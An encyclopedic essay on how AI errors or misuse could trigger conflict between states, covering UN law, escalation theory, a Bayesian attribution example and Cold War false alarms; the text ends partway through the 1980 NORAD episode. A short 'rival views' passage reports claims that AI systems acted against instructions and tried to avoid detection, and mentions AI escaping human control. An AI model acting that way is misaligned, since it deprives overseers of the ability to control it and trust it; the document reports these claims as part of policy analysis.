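# AI failures as a threat to international peace and security, and the case for training AI developers to anticipate geopolitical consequences

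## The argument and where it comes from

Since about 2020, a group of arms control researchers and computer scientists has been making a two-part argument about artificial intelligence (AI). The first part is that AI systems could, through error or misuse, set off or worsen a conflict between states, even if they began as civilian products like chatbots, image generators or camera drones. The second is that the people who build AI should therefore learn to foresee such consequences and work in institutions that let them act on that foresight. One can accept the first part and still doubt the second. A forged recording might well inflame a quarrel between two governments, but a course for engineers might not have prevented the forgery.

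*AI Missteps Could Unravel Global Peace and Security*, published in July 2024 in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, argues that AI failures can threaten international peace and security and that AI developers should be trained to anticipate geopolitical consequences. Vincent Boulanin, who directs research on AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), wrote it with the roboticist Raja Chatila and several others. The article came out of a project that SIPRI ran with the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), and the project's vocabulary comes from diplomacy rather than computer science.

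### "International peace and security"

The phrase "international peace and security" comes from the United Nations' founding treaty, the 1945 Charter, where it has legal consequences. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Council finds that it is, it can ask the parties to accept provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to keep the situation from worsening (Article 40). It can also impose sanctions, or call on states to cut transport, communications and diplomatic ties (Article 41). If it thinks those steps inadequate, it can use military force (Article 42). Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself against an armed attack until the Council has acted. This matters for any argument about error because a government that wrongly believes it is under attack will claim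 the same right.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the term's meaning has developed through the Security Council's practice. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a United Nations guide to that practice, lists threats ranging from wars between states to internal conflicts that spill into a region. It also includes what it calls generic threats: terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the illicit trade in small arms. If the Council ever named AI as a threat, it would most likely be as a generic threat, since a generic threat is a type of danger and need not involve any particular country.

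The Council might not make such a finding, however. Al-Jbori (2026), in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, argues that the Council's findings follow the interests of its five veto-holding members more closely than the facts of a crisis. The Council made a finding over apartheid South Africa and Rwanda, but never over the war in Syria. The United States and China both hold vetoes and are home to leading AI companies, so a formal finding about an incident involving one of those companies' systems would be hard to obtain.

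Writers on AI mostly use the phrase more loosely, for anything that makes conflict between or within states more likely or more severe. The drawback is that it then covers harms only distantly connected to war between states. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) includes weapons development and cyberattacks, but also job losses that lead to social unrest. Many other causes lie between such unrest and a war between states.

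### From weapons talks to civilian AI

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) found that they had made little progress and still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was, what risks it posed and what to do about it. Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, who wrote for SIPRI with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office, expected wider talks on military AI to run into the same trouble. To complement such talks, they proposed working with the scientists and companies who make the technology, before it reaches an army. The UN Secretary-General had already endorsed this approach in 2018.

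They had several reasons. People in academia and industry understand the technical risks better than most ministries do, and arms control has little effect on early research, when many of the important choices are made. They also thought a voluntary approach might be less politically charged than treaty talks while the great powers were competing over AI. They recommended, among other things, that governments support education and training in the AI sector. The training proposal thus began partly as a way to make progress while diplomacy was blocked, which matters when comparing it with binding rules. It could go ahead without a treaty, but nobody had shown that teaching engineers was the best available remedy.

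The 2020 report dealt mainly with military uses of AI. The institute behind it turned further towards civilian AI because of a gap between two sets of negotiations. Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer at UNODA, writes in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* that the weapons talks and the international summits on military AI left out civilian systems, while the European Union's AI Act and the UN's Global Digital Compact left out military ones. Neither set covered civilian systems turned to hostile use. Ovink helped run the project that was meant to fill this gap.

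In October 2022, the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, made the case for funding such training in *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security*. Its precedent is the Islamic State group's use of recreational drones as weapons in Syria. The document argues that such diversion of civilian technology is harder to control with AI because algorithms and data are intangible and change fast, private companies lead the field and guard their code, and people around the world are able to repurpose the technology. The case for training depends heavily on the document's claim that those who work on civilian AI are "too often unaware" of what misuse of their work could do to peace, or hesitate to join arms control discussions.

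The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) approved the project on 18 November 2022 and committed about €1.78 million over three years, with UNODA in charge and SIPRI in support. It limited the project to educating and connecting people, ruled out any new standards, principles or regulation, and left rule-making to states. Twelve days after the approval, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a subject that had interested a few specialists became a matter of public debate. The workshops ran longer than planned, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) moved the end date to 31 March 2026, partly because participants from the Global South were finding it hard to get visas.

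The founding documents mention only "diversion and misuse" by irresponsible actors, not AI systems that fail on their own. Accidents and broader social effects were added later. Boulanin and colleagues cover them fully in the 2025 report, but concede that for most civilian applications, a technical failure will usually have no immediate effect on peace and security. The claim that AI *errors* endanger peace therefore rests on fewer cases than the claim that AI *misuse* does, and it needs an explanation of how a fault in one system could become a problem for governments.

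Diplomats have since begun to discuss civilian AI directly. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies sell general-purpose models to the public. Altman asked for fast and accurate systems for reporting AI incidents, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of threats. Such a debate falls far short of a finding under Article 39, but it would have seemed odd in 2020, when the discussion was about weapons.

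### Misuse, accidents and structure

The standard classification of AI risks comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). One of its categories, misuse risk, is harm from deliberate abuse of a system. During Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, for example, somebody circulated a fake audio clip in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia, but researchers still dispute whether the clip changed the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved.

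Accident risk is the risk of harm from a system's intended use, without malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Boulanin and colleagues extend the category to systems that work as designed and still do damage. They cite social media recommendation algorithms, which they say deepened political polarisation while successfully showing people what they liked.

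Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes the conditions in which people and states act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed leaders with largely defensive aims towards war. Yet no train malfunctioned and nobody abused the railways. AI could have a similar effect if, for example, better tracking of submarines and missile launchers made a state fear for its nuclear deterrent and tempted it to strike early in a crisis.

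The three overlap, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 shows. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers worried that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. They already knew why braking mattered, but they worked in a place that penalized caution. This suggests that the remedy is not mainly a matter of knowledge, so the second half of the argument has to include institutions as well as teaching.

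### Dual use and responsible innovation

A technology is dual-use if it serves peaceful ends and can also serve military or other harmful ones. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also have civilian uses. Export control officials still use it for goods with both civilian and military uses. In debates about AI, the term usually has a broader meaning that includes cybercrime and political manipulation.

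Many ordinary products are dual-use in this sense, including the Toyota pick-up trucks that the Islamic State group used, and nobody concluded from this that car designers needed training in geopolitics. Boulanin and his co-authors argue that AI is different because it lowers the skill and money that some sophisticated attacks require, lets attackers work at far greater scale, and may open up new ways of doing harm. Ovink gives an example of the last point from chemistry in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Researchers took a model that predicted toxicity so that drug designers could avoid it, and adapted it to generate toxic molecules instead. It proposed 40,000 molecules in six hours. The molecules existed only as computer designs, and the researchers published the episode as a warning. Ovink argues that AI developers, unlike life scientists, don't have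 a long history of discussing such risks with arms control experts.

"AI developer" here means anyone who researches, builds or releases AI systems, including academics and product managers as well as engineers. Some writers prefer "AI practitioner". The project aims to get these people to practise responsible innovation, which means identifying, weighing and reducing the possible harms of research or a product while the work is still under way. The most cited definition, by the policy scholar René von Schomberg, describes a process in which innovators and society "become mutually responsive to each other" about whether an innovation is acceptable, sustainable and desirable. A drone maker, for example, might ask before release who else would want a feature that follows a moving person, how much damage they could do with it, and whether to restrict it or leave it out.

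The drone case also shows that a developer can foresee a use, object to it and still fail to stop it. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed any military use of its products, but soldiers have flown them in huge numbers in Ukraine. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that there is no common method for implementing responsible innovation and no means of enforcing it.

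### Rival views

Some critics would object that states and armed forces cause wars, and that developers have little influence over them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, argues that military officials determine what AI does on the battlefield by choosing suppliers, systems and tasks, though she also thinks oversight during development could help. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write more generally that when a danger is structural, changing one person's behaviour often leaves the risk about the same. Large-scale training would change many people's behaviour, but not the competition between their employers or their governments.

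Others hold that binding rules matter more than education. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres points out that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, and calls again for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI have moved much closer to this position, and now say that self-governance will not be enough and that governments must set minimum standards.

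States still disagree, however, about international rules for AI. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI at the September meeting, while China called for shared governance. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on controls for itself. Rules would also need technical people to write them, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues for involving AI experts directly in regulating military systems. To that extent, educating developers would support regulation rather than replace it.

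A third camp thinks the larger danger is loss of control, in which very capable AI systems evade or resist human attempts to direct them. In 2025 Boulanin and colleagues wrote that many in the field found this scenario highly implausible. But in September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that some systems from leading companies had already acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection, and Amodei named loss of control as one of two major risks. If they are right, a curriculum that concentrates on what hostile people might do with a product omits the danger posed by the product itself.

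Others take the opposite view, that attention should go to harms already occurring, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, and poor pay and conditions for the workers who label training data. In his essay for the Observer Research Foundation, Ovink complains that prominent warnings about AI focus on hypothetical future systems while misuse of present ones gets too little attention. Boulanin and his co-authors try to ease this dispute by arguing that responsible innovation can address every type of risk, so work on one need not take away from work on another. That may be true of a method, but money and experts' time are limited. Their report cites an estimate that philanthropic funders put $110–130 million into research on speculative existential risks from AI in 2024, and notes the complaint that this steered researchers away from more immediate harms.

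## Theory: how an AI error could become a crisis between states

A software fault becomes a crisis between states only when people in some government notice it, decide what it means and act on that. Most of the theory about how this could happen dates from the Cold War, when strategists worried that seagulls on a radar screen might be mistaken for an attack. The routes to crisis they described do not require AI, so the useful question about each one is whether AI makes it more likely.

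### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as from protest to sanctions to the use of force. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, divided escalation into three types by cause in its 2008 monograph *Dangerous Thresholds*. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly escalates the conflict, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. When United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China sent in its army. Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody on the responsible side intended,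 such as a bomber crew hitting the wrong city.

The same uncrewed patrol boat could be involved in accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation. If a navigation fault takes it into foreign waters and the neighbour opens fire, the escalation is accidental. If the navy sends it to follow a foreign submarine and considers this routine, but the submarine's owner sees it as preparation for a first strike, the escalation is inadvertent. If an admiral orders it to ram another vessel, the escalation is deliberate.

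The remedies differ too. Threats may deter a government from escalating on purpose, but they are useless against one that does not realise its actions will escalate the conflict. That government needs information instead. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and well-trained operators, and engineers can contribute most here. The remedies can also conflict, since keeping forces on high alert may deter an attack but also creates more opportunities for an accident.

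Real events often mix the types. *Dangerous Thresholds* gives the example of a government that retaliates because of a false report of an enemy attack. The retaliation is deliberate, but it resembles an accident because it rests on a false belief. Most of the scenarios that worry writers on AI similarly combine an accident on one side with a deliberate response on the other.

### An accident read as an attack

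In the basic sequence, one state's AI system does something harmful that nobody ordered. Another state sees the effects but not the cause, and has to guess at the intention. It then chooses a response based on that guess and on what it expects to happen if it waits.

AI mainly makes it harder to guess whether an act was intended. Officials on both sides of a border have a fair idea of how human pilots get lost and stray across it, but much less experience of how machine-learning systems go wrong. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on the ethics of developing such weapons, points out that current systems tend to be brittle, meaning that they work badly in circumstances their makers did not prepare them for, and that operators may not notice when this happens. Many are also opaque, so nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did. A rival may then be unable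 to tell whether the behaviour reflects a human intention, and may assume the worst to protect itself. The responsible government may know little more, and the rival could not easily tell an honest admission of this from a lie.

Attribution means working out who caused an incident and whether they meant to. Civilian systems complicate both. A company in one country may run a program on servers in a second country for a customer in a third, and a criminal may have taken control of it. Weapons have the same problem because an adversary can hack their code, as Sacks (2023) notes in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that an AI system outside human control could become a threat on the scale of a state,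 and that it might be impossible to deter. If such a system carried out an attack, there would be no government behind it for the victim to identify.

Poor attribution can lead a state to retaliate against an innocent one. It can also weaken deterrence, because a guilty state may expect to escape retaliation.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. State A discovers that a program running in State B has broken into the control network of A's electricity grid. The automated intrusion could be an attack, or it could come from an AI agent that a company in B built to test its clients' security and that exceeded its limits.

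Given the state of relations with B, A's analysts start with a 0.3 chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They then find that the program went for the grid's controls and ignored the billing records. They would expect to see this in 80% of deliberate attacks and 40% of accidents. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

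An accident is still the more likely explanation. But suppose that ignoring a real attack would harm A twice as much as retaliating against an innocent neighbour. If *p* is the probability of an attack, A's expected loss is 2*p* if it holds back and 1 − *p* if it retaliates, so retaliating has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above one third. At 0.46, A retaliates without panicking or miscalculating, even though it believes that it is probably making a mistake.

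Now suppose B promptly says that the intrusion was an error. If states make such an admission in 90% of real accidents, and attackers feign one in 20% of attacks, the chance of an attack becomes:

(0.24 × 0.2) / (0.24 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.9) = 0.048 / 0.3 = 0.16

That is well under one third, so A holds back. But an attacker who knows this has a good reason to lie. If attackers fake an admission 90% of the time, admissions are equally common after accidents and attacks, so B's statement gives A no information and the chance stays at 0.46. With these numbers, an admission no longer prevents retaliation if attackers fake it more than about 53% of the time.

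An admission therefore helps only if A can check it. B might hand over the program's logs, let A's engineers question the company, or shut the agent down while A watches. An honest government could take these steps more easily than a lying one. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) proposed something similar for nuclear accidents. He thought that telling an enemy about an accident would in itself calm the enemy somewhat, but he also wanted observers whom a government could invite in during an emergency to see for themselves and report home.

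With the same figures, if A expects honest states to admit errors quickly, B's silence raises A's estimate of the probability that the incident was an attack to about 0.87. But B's government can't admit an error it hasn't heard about, so a company that takes a week to tell its own ministry could make an innocent state look guilty. This is one of the few points in the theory where a civilian developer's conduct directly affects what a foreign government believes.

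Whether a fault becomes a crisis also depends on politics, which developers don't control and which can change from one year to the next. If relations were good and the analysts began at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same evidence would raise their estimate only to 0.18, and A would hold back even without hearing from B.

The example is simplified. State A has only two options and has to pick one immediately, while a real government could protest, disconnect the affected network, or wait a few days for more evidence. The danger depends largely on whether the government believes it can safely wait.

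### Time pressure and automated advice

Schelling thought this belief was central. A state that gains nothing by striking an hour before its enemy can wait for better evidence. But if striking first brings a large advantage, a false alarm puts great pressure on a state to act, and also on its enemy, which knows about that pressure. In the worked example, this advantage increases the harm A would suffer by ignoring a real attack. If that harm were six times the harm of a mistaken retaliation, A would retaliate whenever it put the probability of a real attack above one in seven, or about 0.14, so it would strike even after an admission that it mostly believed.

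He therefore distinguished forces that are prone to accidents from forces that are prone to accidental war. Bombers that are constantly in the air may crash more often than bombers on the ground. But a government that knows some of its bombers would survive a surprise attack has less need to react at once to an ambiguous warning. Similarly, an AI system that makes frequent errors may be less dangerous, if people have days to correct them, than a very accurate system whose errors must be caught within four minutes.

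Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that military AI is shortening the time available for human judgement, because armed forces process information and coordinate responses faster and rivals copy them so as not to fall behind. Garcia expects commanders to rely more on the recommendations of AI decision-support systems and less on detailed analysis. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists have measured it in other settings, but its effect in a crisis depends on how the advice is passed on. For example, an AI system could flag an intrusion as hostile, an analyst with only ten minutes to spare could put the finding in a memo, and an adviser could repeat it to the head of government, who would seem to have three sources when all of them rested on the same AI output. If A's analysts counted one piece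 of evidence as two independent pieces, they would put the chance of an attack at 0.63 instead of 0.46.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objects that writers on "destabilising" AI often ignore the calming effect of better information. It also argues that because wars are rare, a model trained on the historical record should treat war as an unlikely explanation for most events, such as a rival's extra surveillance flights. That is reasonable for a model trained on real history, but less reassuring for a warning system trained on simulated attacks because its makers had too few real ones, since attacks may be far more common in the simulations than in life. The paper also acknowledges that a rival's automated warning system might fail to distinguish a show of resolve from a deliberate escalation.

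### Automated systems reacting to each other

In the scenarios so far, a person makes the decision, even if hurriedly. The risk changes if both sides let machines respond on their own. For example, one state's cyber defence system detects a probe and disables the server it came from. The other state's system treats the loss as an attack and disables something in return. This can happen even when both systems work as instructed. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that such exchanges could happen too fast for humans to control.

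Some writers call this a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading algorithms reacted to one another. The analogy is imperfect because a stock exchange can halt trading for everybody, while two hostile states have no common authority that could stop both systems, and each would hesitate to switch off its own first. But a flash war also requires both governments to have let machines retaliate. That is easier to imagine for computer networks than for missiles, and the damage may stay limited until a person decides to escalate.

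### False information

AI can also start a crisis, or worsen an existing one, by producing false information. The cause may be misuse, as when someone forges a recording of a general ordering an attack, or error, as when a chatbot gives users an account of a border clash that never happened.

The false report can anger the public, and a leader who knows the report is doubtful may still think it politically dangerous to seem weak. The report can also mislead leaders directly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry about policymakers who have to deal with huge streams of AI-generated data under time pressure while third parties use AI to deceive them. A small state or an armed group that wants two larger powers to fight could forge evidence against one of them.

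Forgery also does harm by making true statements less credible. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that disinformation and synthetic media undermine the shared information that governments rely on to calm a crisis. In the worked example, State B's admission had some value because A knew that it came from B and could estimate how often such statements were false. If anyone can produce a convincing video of B's foreign minister apologising, or refusing to, A has to authenticate the message before weighing it. Governments have diplomats and private channels for this purpose, but their citizens mostly don't.

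### Proxy wars that draw in larger powers

In a proxy war, outside powers support opposing sides without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues break the danger into four steps. A smaller war starts, great powers become involved on opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and attempts to defuse that pressure fail. The overall risk is the product of the chances at each step, so it is low if any one step is unlikely.

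AI could affect several of the steps. An autonomous drone supplied to a local army might misidentify its target and kill the other side's foreign advisers. Shared AI surveillance could involve a patron more deeply in its client's operations. If weapons act in seconds, the patron has less opportunity to restrain its client or to deny responsibility. The chain is very short in the South China Sea, where China and the Philippines regularly confront each other near Second Thomas Shoal and the United States has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines.

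The Cold War seems to count against this theory, because dozens of proxy wars led to no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but well managed. The superpowers had direct channels of communication, hours to decide, ties to their clients loose enough to keep some distance, and a common understanding of each other's nuclear red lines. AI could weaken several of these. Their reply is plausible, but the absence of direct war is also consistent with low danger. The count of zero also depends on which states are included. American and Chinese troops fought each other for more than two years in Korea, which *Dangerous Thresholds* treats as a leading case of inadvertent escalation.

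Proxy wars can also keep great powers apart. Russia pursued its aims in eastern Ukraine through proxies from 2014, and its much larger confrontation with the West came when it abandoned that approach and invaded openly in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI is "somewhat likely" to make escalation from proxy wars more common, but they are less confident about the size of the change, which they say may be small.

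### Fear of a rival's lead

A pre-emptive attack is a response to an enemy strike that seems imminent. A preventive attack comes earlier, when a state expects a rival to become much stronger and would rather fight now than later. A state might launch a preventive attack on a rival's data centres if it believes the rival is about to build AI systems far more capable than its own, perhaps good enough to cripple its command network.

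This reasoning has precedents. *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) doubts most stories of unintended war but accepts that states sometimes fight to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous capability, and cites the Israeli attack on Iraq in 1981 and the American one in 2003. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found this kind of thinking among German, Russian and French leaders before the First World War.

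Errors can arise when a state estimates its rival's strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability cannot be counted the way inspectors count missiles, and that capability tests are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same laboratory and reach very different conclusions. The 2003 Iraq war shows that a wrong estimate can be enough to lead to war, since Iraq turned out not to have the weapons programmes that Washington had described.

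Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. An attack might not end the rival's programme. And the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, which makes bombing the other's data centres look insane. The nuclear reason is the strongest. The first is already weakening, since the article quotes President Trump announcing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Still, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They consider such fears especially dangerous over Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

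### The case against accidental war

All of this assumes that an accident or a misreading can lead to war, and some historians and political scientists think this hardly ever happens. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found few that started that way. In his view, leaders go to war because they expect to gain more by fighting than by staying at peace, though they do not intend the war to last as long as it does, or to lose it.

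Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, and Turpin apply this to China. An American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but neither brought the United States and China close to war. They argue that if such a mishap led to war today, it would be because Beijing had already decided to fight and wanted an excuse.

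The outbreak of the First World War used to be the favourite example of those who argue that wars can start by accident. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, writes that modern research attributes it to deliberate choices, and Trachtenberg's work on the mobilisations of 1914 supports this view. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, adds that leaders often hold back when the stakes are highest. For example, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States chose not to retaliate.

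So the sceptics can accept that AI systems will fail, even spectacularly, because a failure would lead to war only through a series of decisions, and somebody can stop at each of them. Pottinger and Turpin also argue that fear of accidental war does harm. If Beijing thinks a collision at sea would frighten Washington into withdrawing its ships, it has less reason to avoid collisions. Loud warnings about AI accidents could do similar harm, although Pottinger and Turpin's account of what Beijing believes is partly guesswork.

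Some of this disagreement is about words. If a war counts as deliberate whenever somebody decided to fight it, accidental wars are impossible by definition, however much accidents matter. Schelling agreed with the sceptics that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." But he argued that accidents can trigger decisions, so governments should try to make the decisions safer as well as prevent the accidents. A leader who retaliates against an imaginary attack has made a choice, but would not have faced it without the false alarm.

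Blainey's own theory also allows AI a larger role in causing war than his followers tend to notice. He held that anything that makes leaders more optimistic about a war is a cause of war. By that definition, a planning system that wrongly forecast a quick victory would be a cause of war, even without a collision or false alarm.

Even some sceptics of accidental war allow for exceptions. The Diplomat's *North Korea and the Fallacy of Accidental Wars* (2013) accepts that the risk rises when rivals communicate badly, when domestic quarrels drive foreign policy, or when leaders lack full control of their armed forces. A crisis can also become harder to stop as it goes on. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague security think tank HCSS, observes that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself, however small the original stakes.

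### Normal accidents and threats that leave something to chance

The best-known argument that accidents are unavoidable comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which identifies two properties that make a technology dangerous. In a system with interactive complexity, the parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. In a system with tight coupling, one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Where a system has both, small faults will sooner or later combine into a large failure, even if everybody is competent. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds complexity.

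The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this view against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The rival view, high-reliability theory, holds that disciplined organisations with good training and plenty of backups can run hazardous technology safely. Sagan found a disturbing number of close calls in an organisation that had every reason to be careful, and he thought they fitted Perrow's theory better. No accidental nuclear war occurred, so a believer in high reliability could take the same close calls as evidence that the system worked. Sagan answered that the system had often failed and that individuals' common sense had made up for it.

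AI systems seem to fit Perrow's description well. They are complex and opaque, military ones often combine components from several private companies, and they can act faster than people can follow. If Perrow was right, better-trained engineers would reduce the number of accidents but could not eliminate them, and it might do more good to loosen the coupling, for instance by requiring a pause before any automated retaliation. But the theory only predicts accidents, and a sceptic can accept it and still argue that leaders will stop before an accident becomes a war.

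Schelling's work on brinkmanship addresses that reply more directly. A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described a more believable kind, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that sends warships towards a blockade or puts its bombers on alert creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls, and each side hopes that the other will give way first. Such a war would involve both choice and accident, because leaders choose to run the risk and an accident may then determine the result. Lin-Greenberg would answer that rivals usually find a way out in time. But brinkmanship also works if the other side only believes in the risk, so its success does not prove that the risk is real.

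Sacks, a Marine Corps reserve officer, writes that the uncertainty in the Cold War came from people, such as a commander who might act without orders, and that with autonomous weapons it also comes from code. He imagines a blockade by uncrewed ships instructed to attack any vessel that comes within a set distance. If the ships are reliable and the approaching fleet knows it, both sides know where the line is, which Sacks considers the most stable arrangement. If the ships are unpredictable and neither side knows what they will do, both are gambling. A programming mistake in the ships would change the odds of war without either government knowing.

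### The missing probabilities

None of these theories can be used to estimate how likely such a war is. *War Is in the Error Term* gives one reason, which concerns theories that explain war by uncertainty. States that are uncertain about each other sometimes fight and sometimes stay at peace. If researchers could predict which would happen, the governments concerned presumably could too, and would not have been uncertain.

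History does not fill the gap, because there have been so few relevant wars. Suppose, for illustration, that there were forty proxy wars during the Cold War, each with a 2% chance of turning into a war between the superpowers. The chance that none of them would do so would still have been about 45%. The actual record is therefore compatible with either a serious risk or almost none.

In *Accidental War*, a Cold War essay in New Left Review, Goldstein and Miller argued that no control system can anticipate every kind of aberrant behaviour, and so rejected the armed forces' assurances that their precautions would keep up with new technology. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the risk at zero, but it does not help us judge whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million, and the case for spending money on prevention depends heavily on which it is. Researchers can count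 how often AI systems fail and study how people and models respond to ambiguous incidents, but the chance that a government would then go to war is much harder to estimate.

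## Historical record: false alarms and mistaken attacks before modern AI

Governments have relied on fallible warning systems since the early Cold War, so there is some record of how people respond when a system falsely warns of an attack or a weapon hits an unintended target. Eight episodes most closely resemble the AI failures that worry arms control researchers. All involved military equipment, but none involved modern machine learning, so they are evidence about AI only by analogy.

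### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data got into the live warning display in a way nobody could later reproduce. The collection corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake.

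On November 9, 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars that should have detected them were working normally and had picked up nothing. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, reports that officers spotted such anomalies within a minute and ruled out an attack in under six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took them eight minutes. In a real attack, a president would have had about as long, perhaps three to seven minutes, to order retaliation.

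Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews did go on higher alert and that bomber crews went to their planes.

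Five days later, after the story had reached the press, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a senior State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting. The two governments could communicate easily enough, but the exchange left relations slightly worse.

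A faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents caused the next alarms. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), bomber crews had orders to start their engines in less than two minutes. NORAD's own screen, which got its data by another route, showed nothing unusual, and NORAD could not see what it was sending out.

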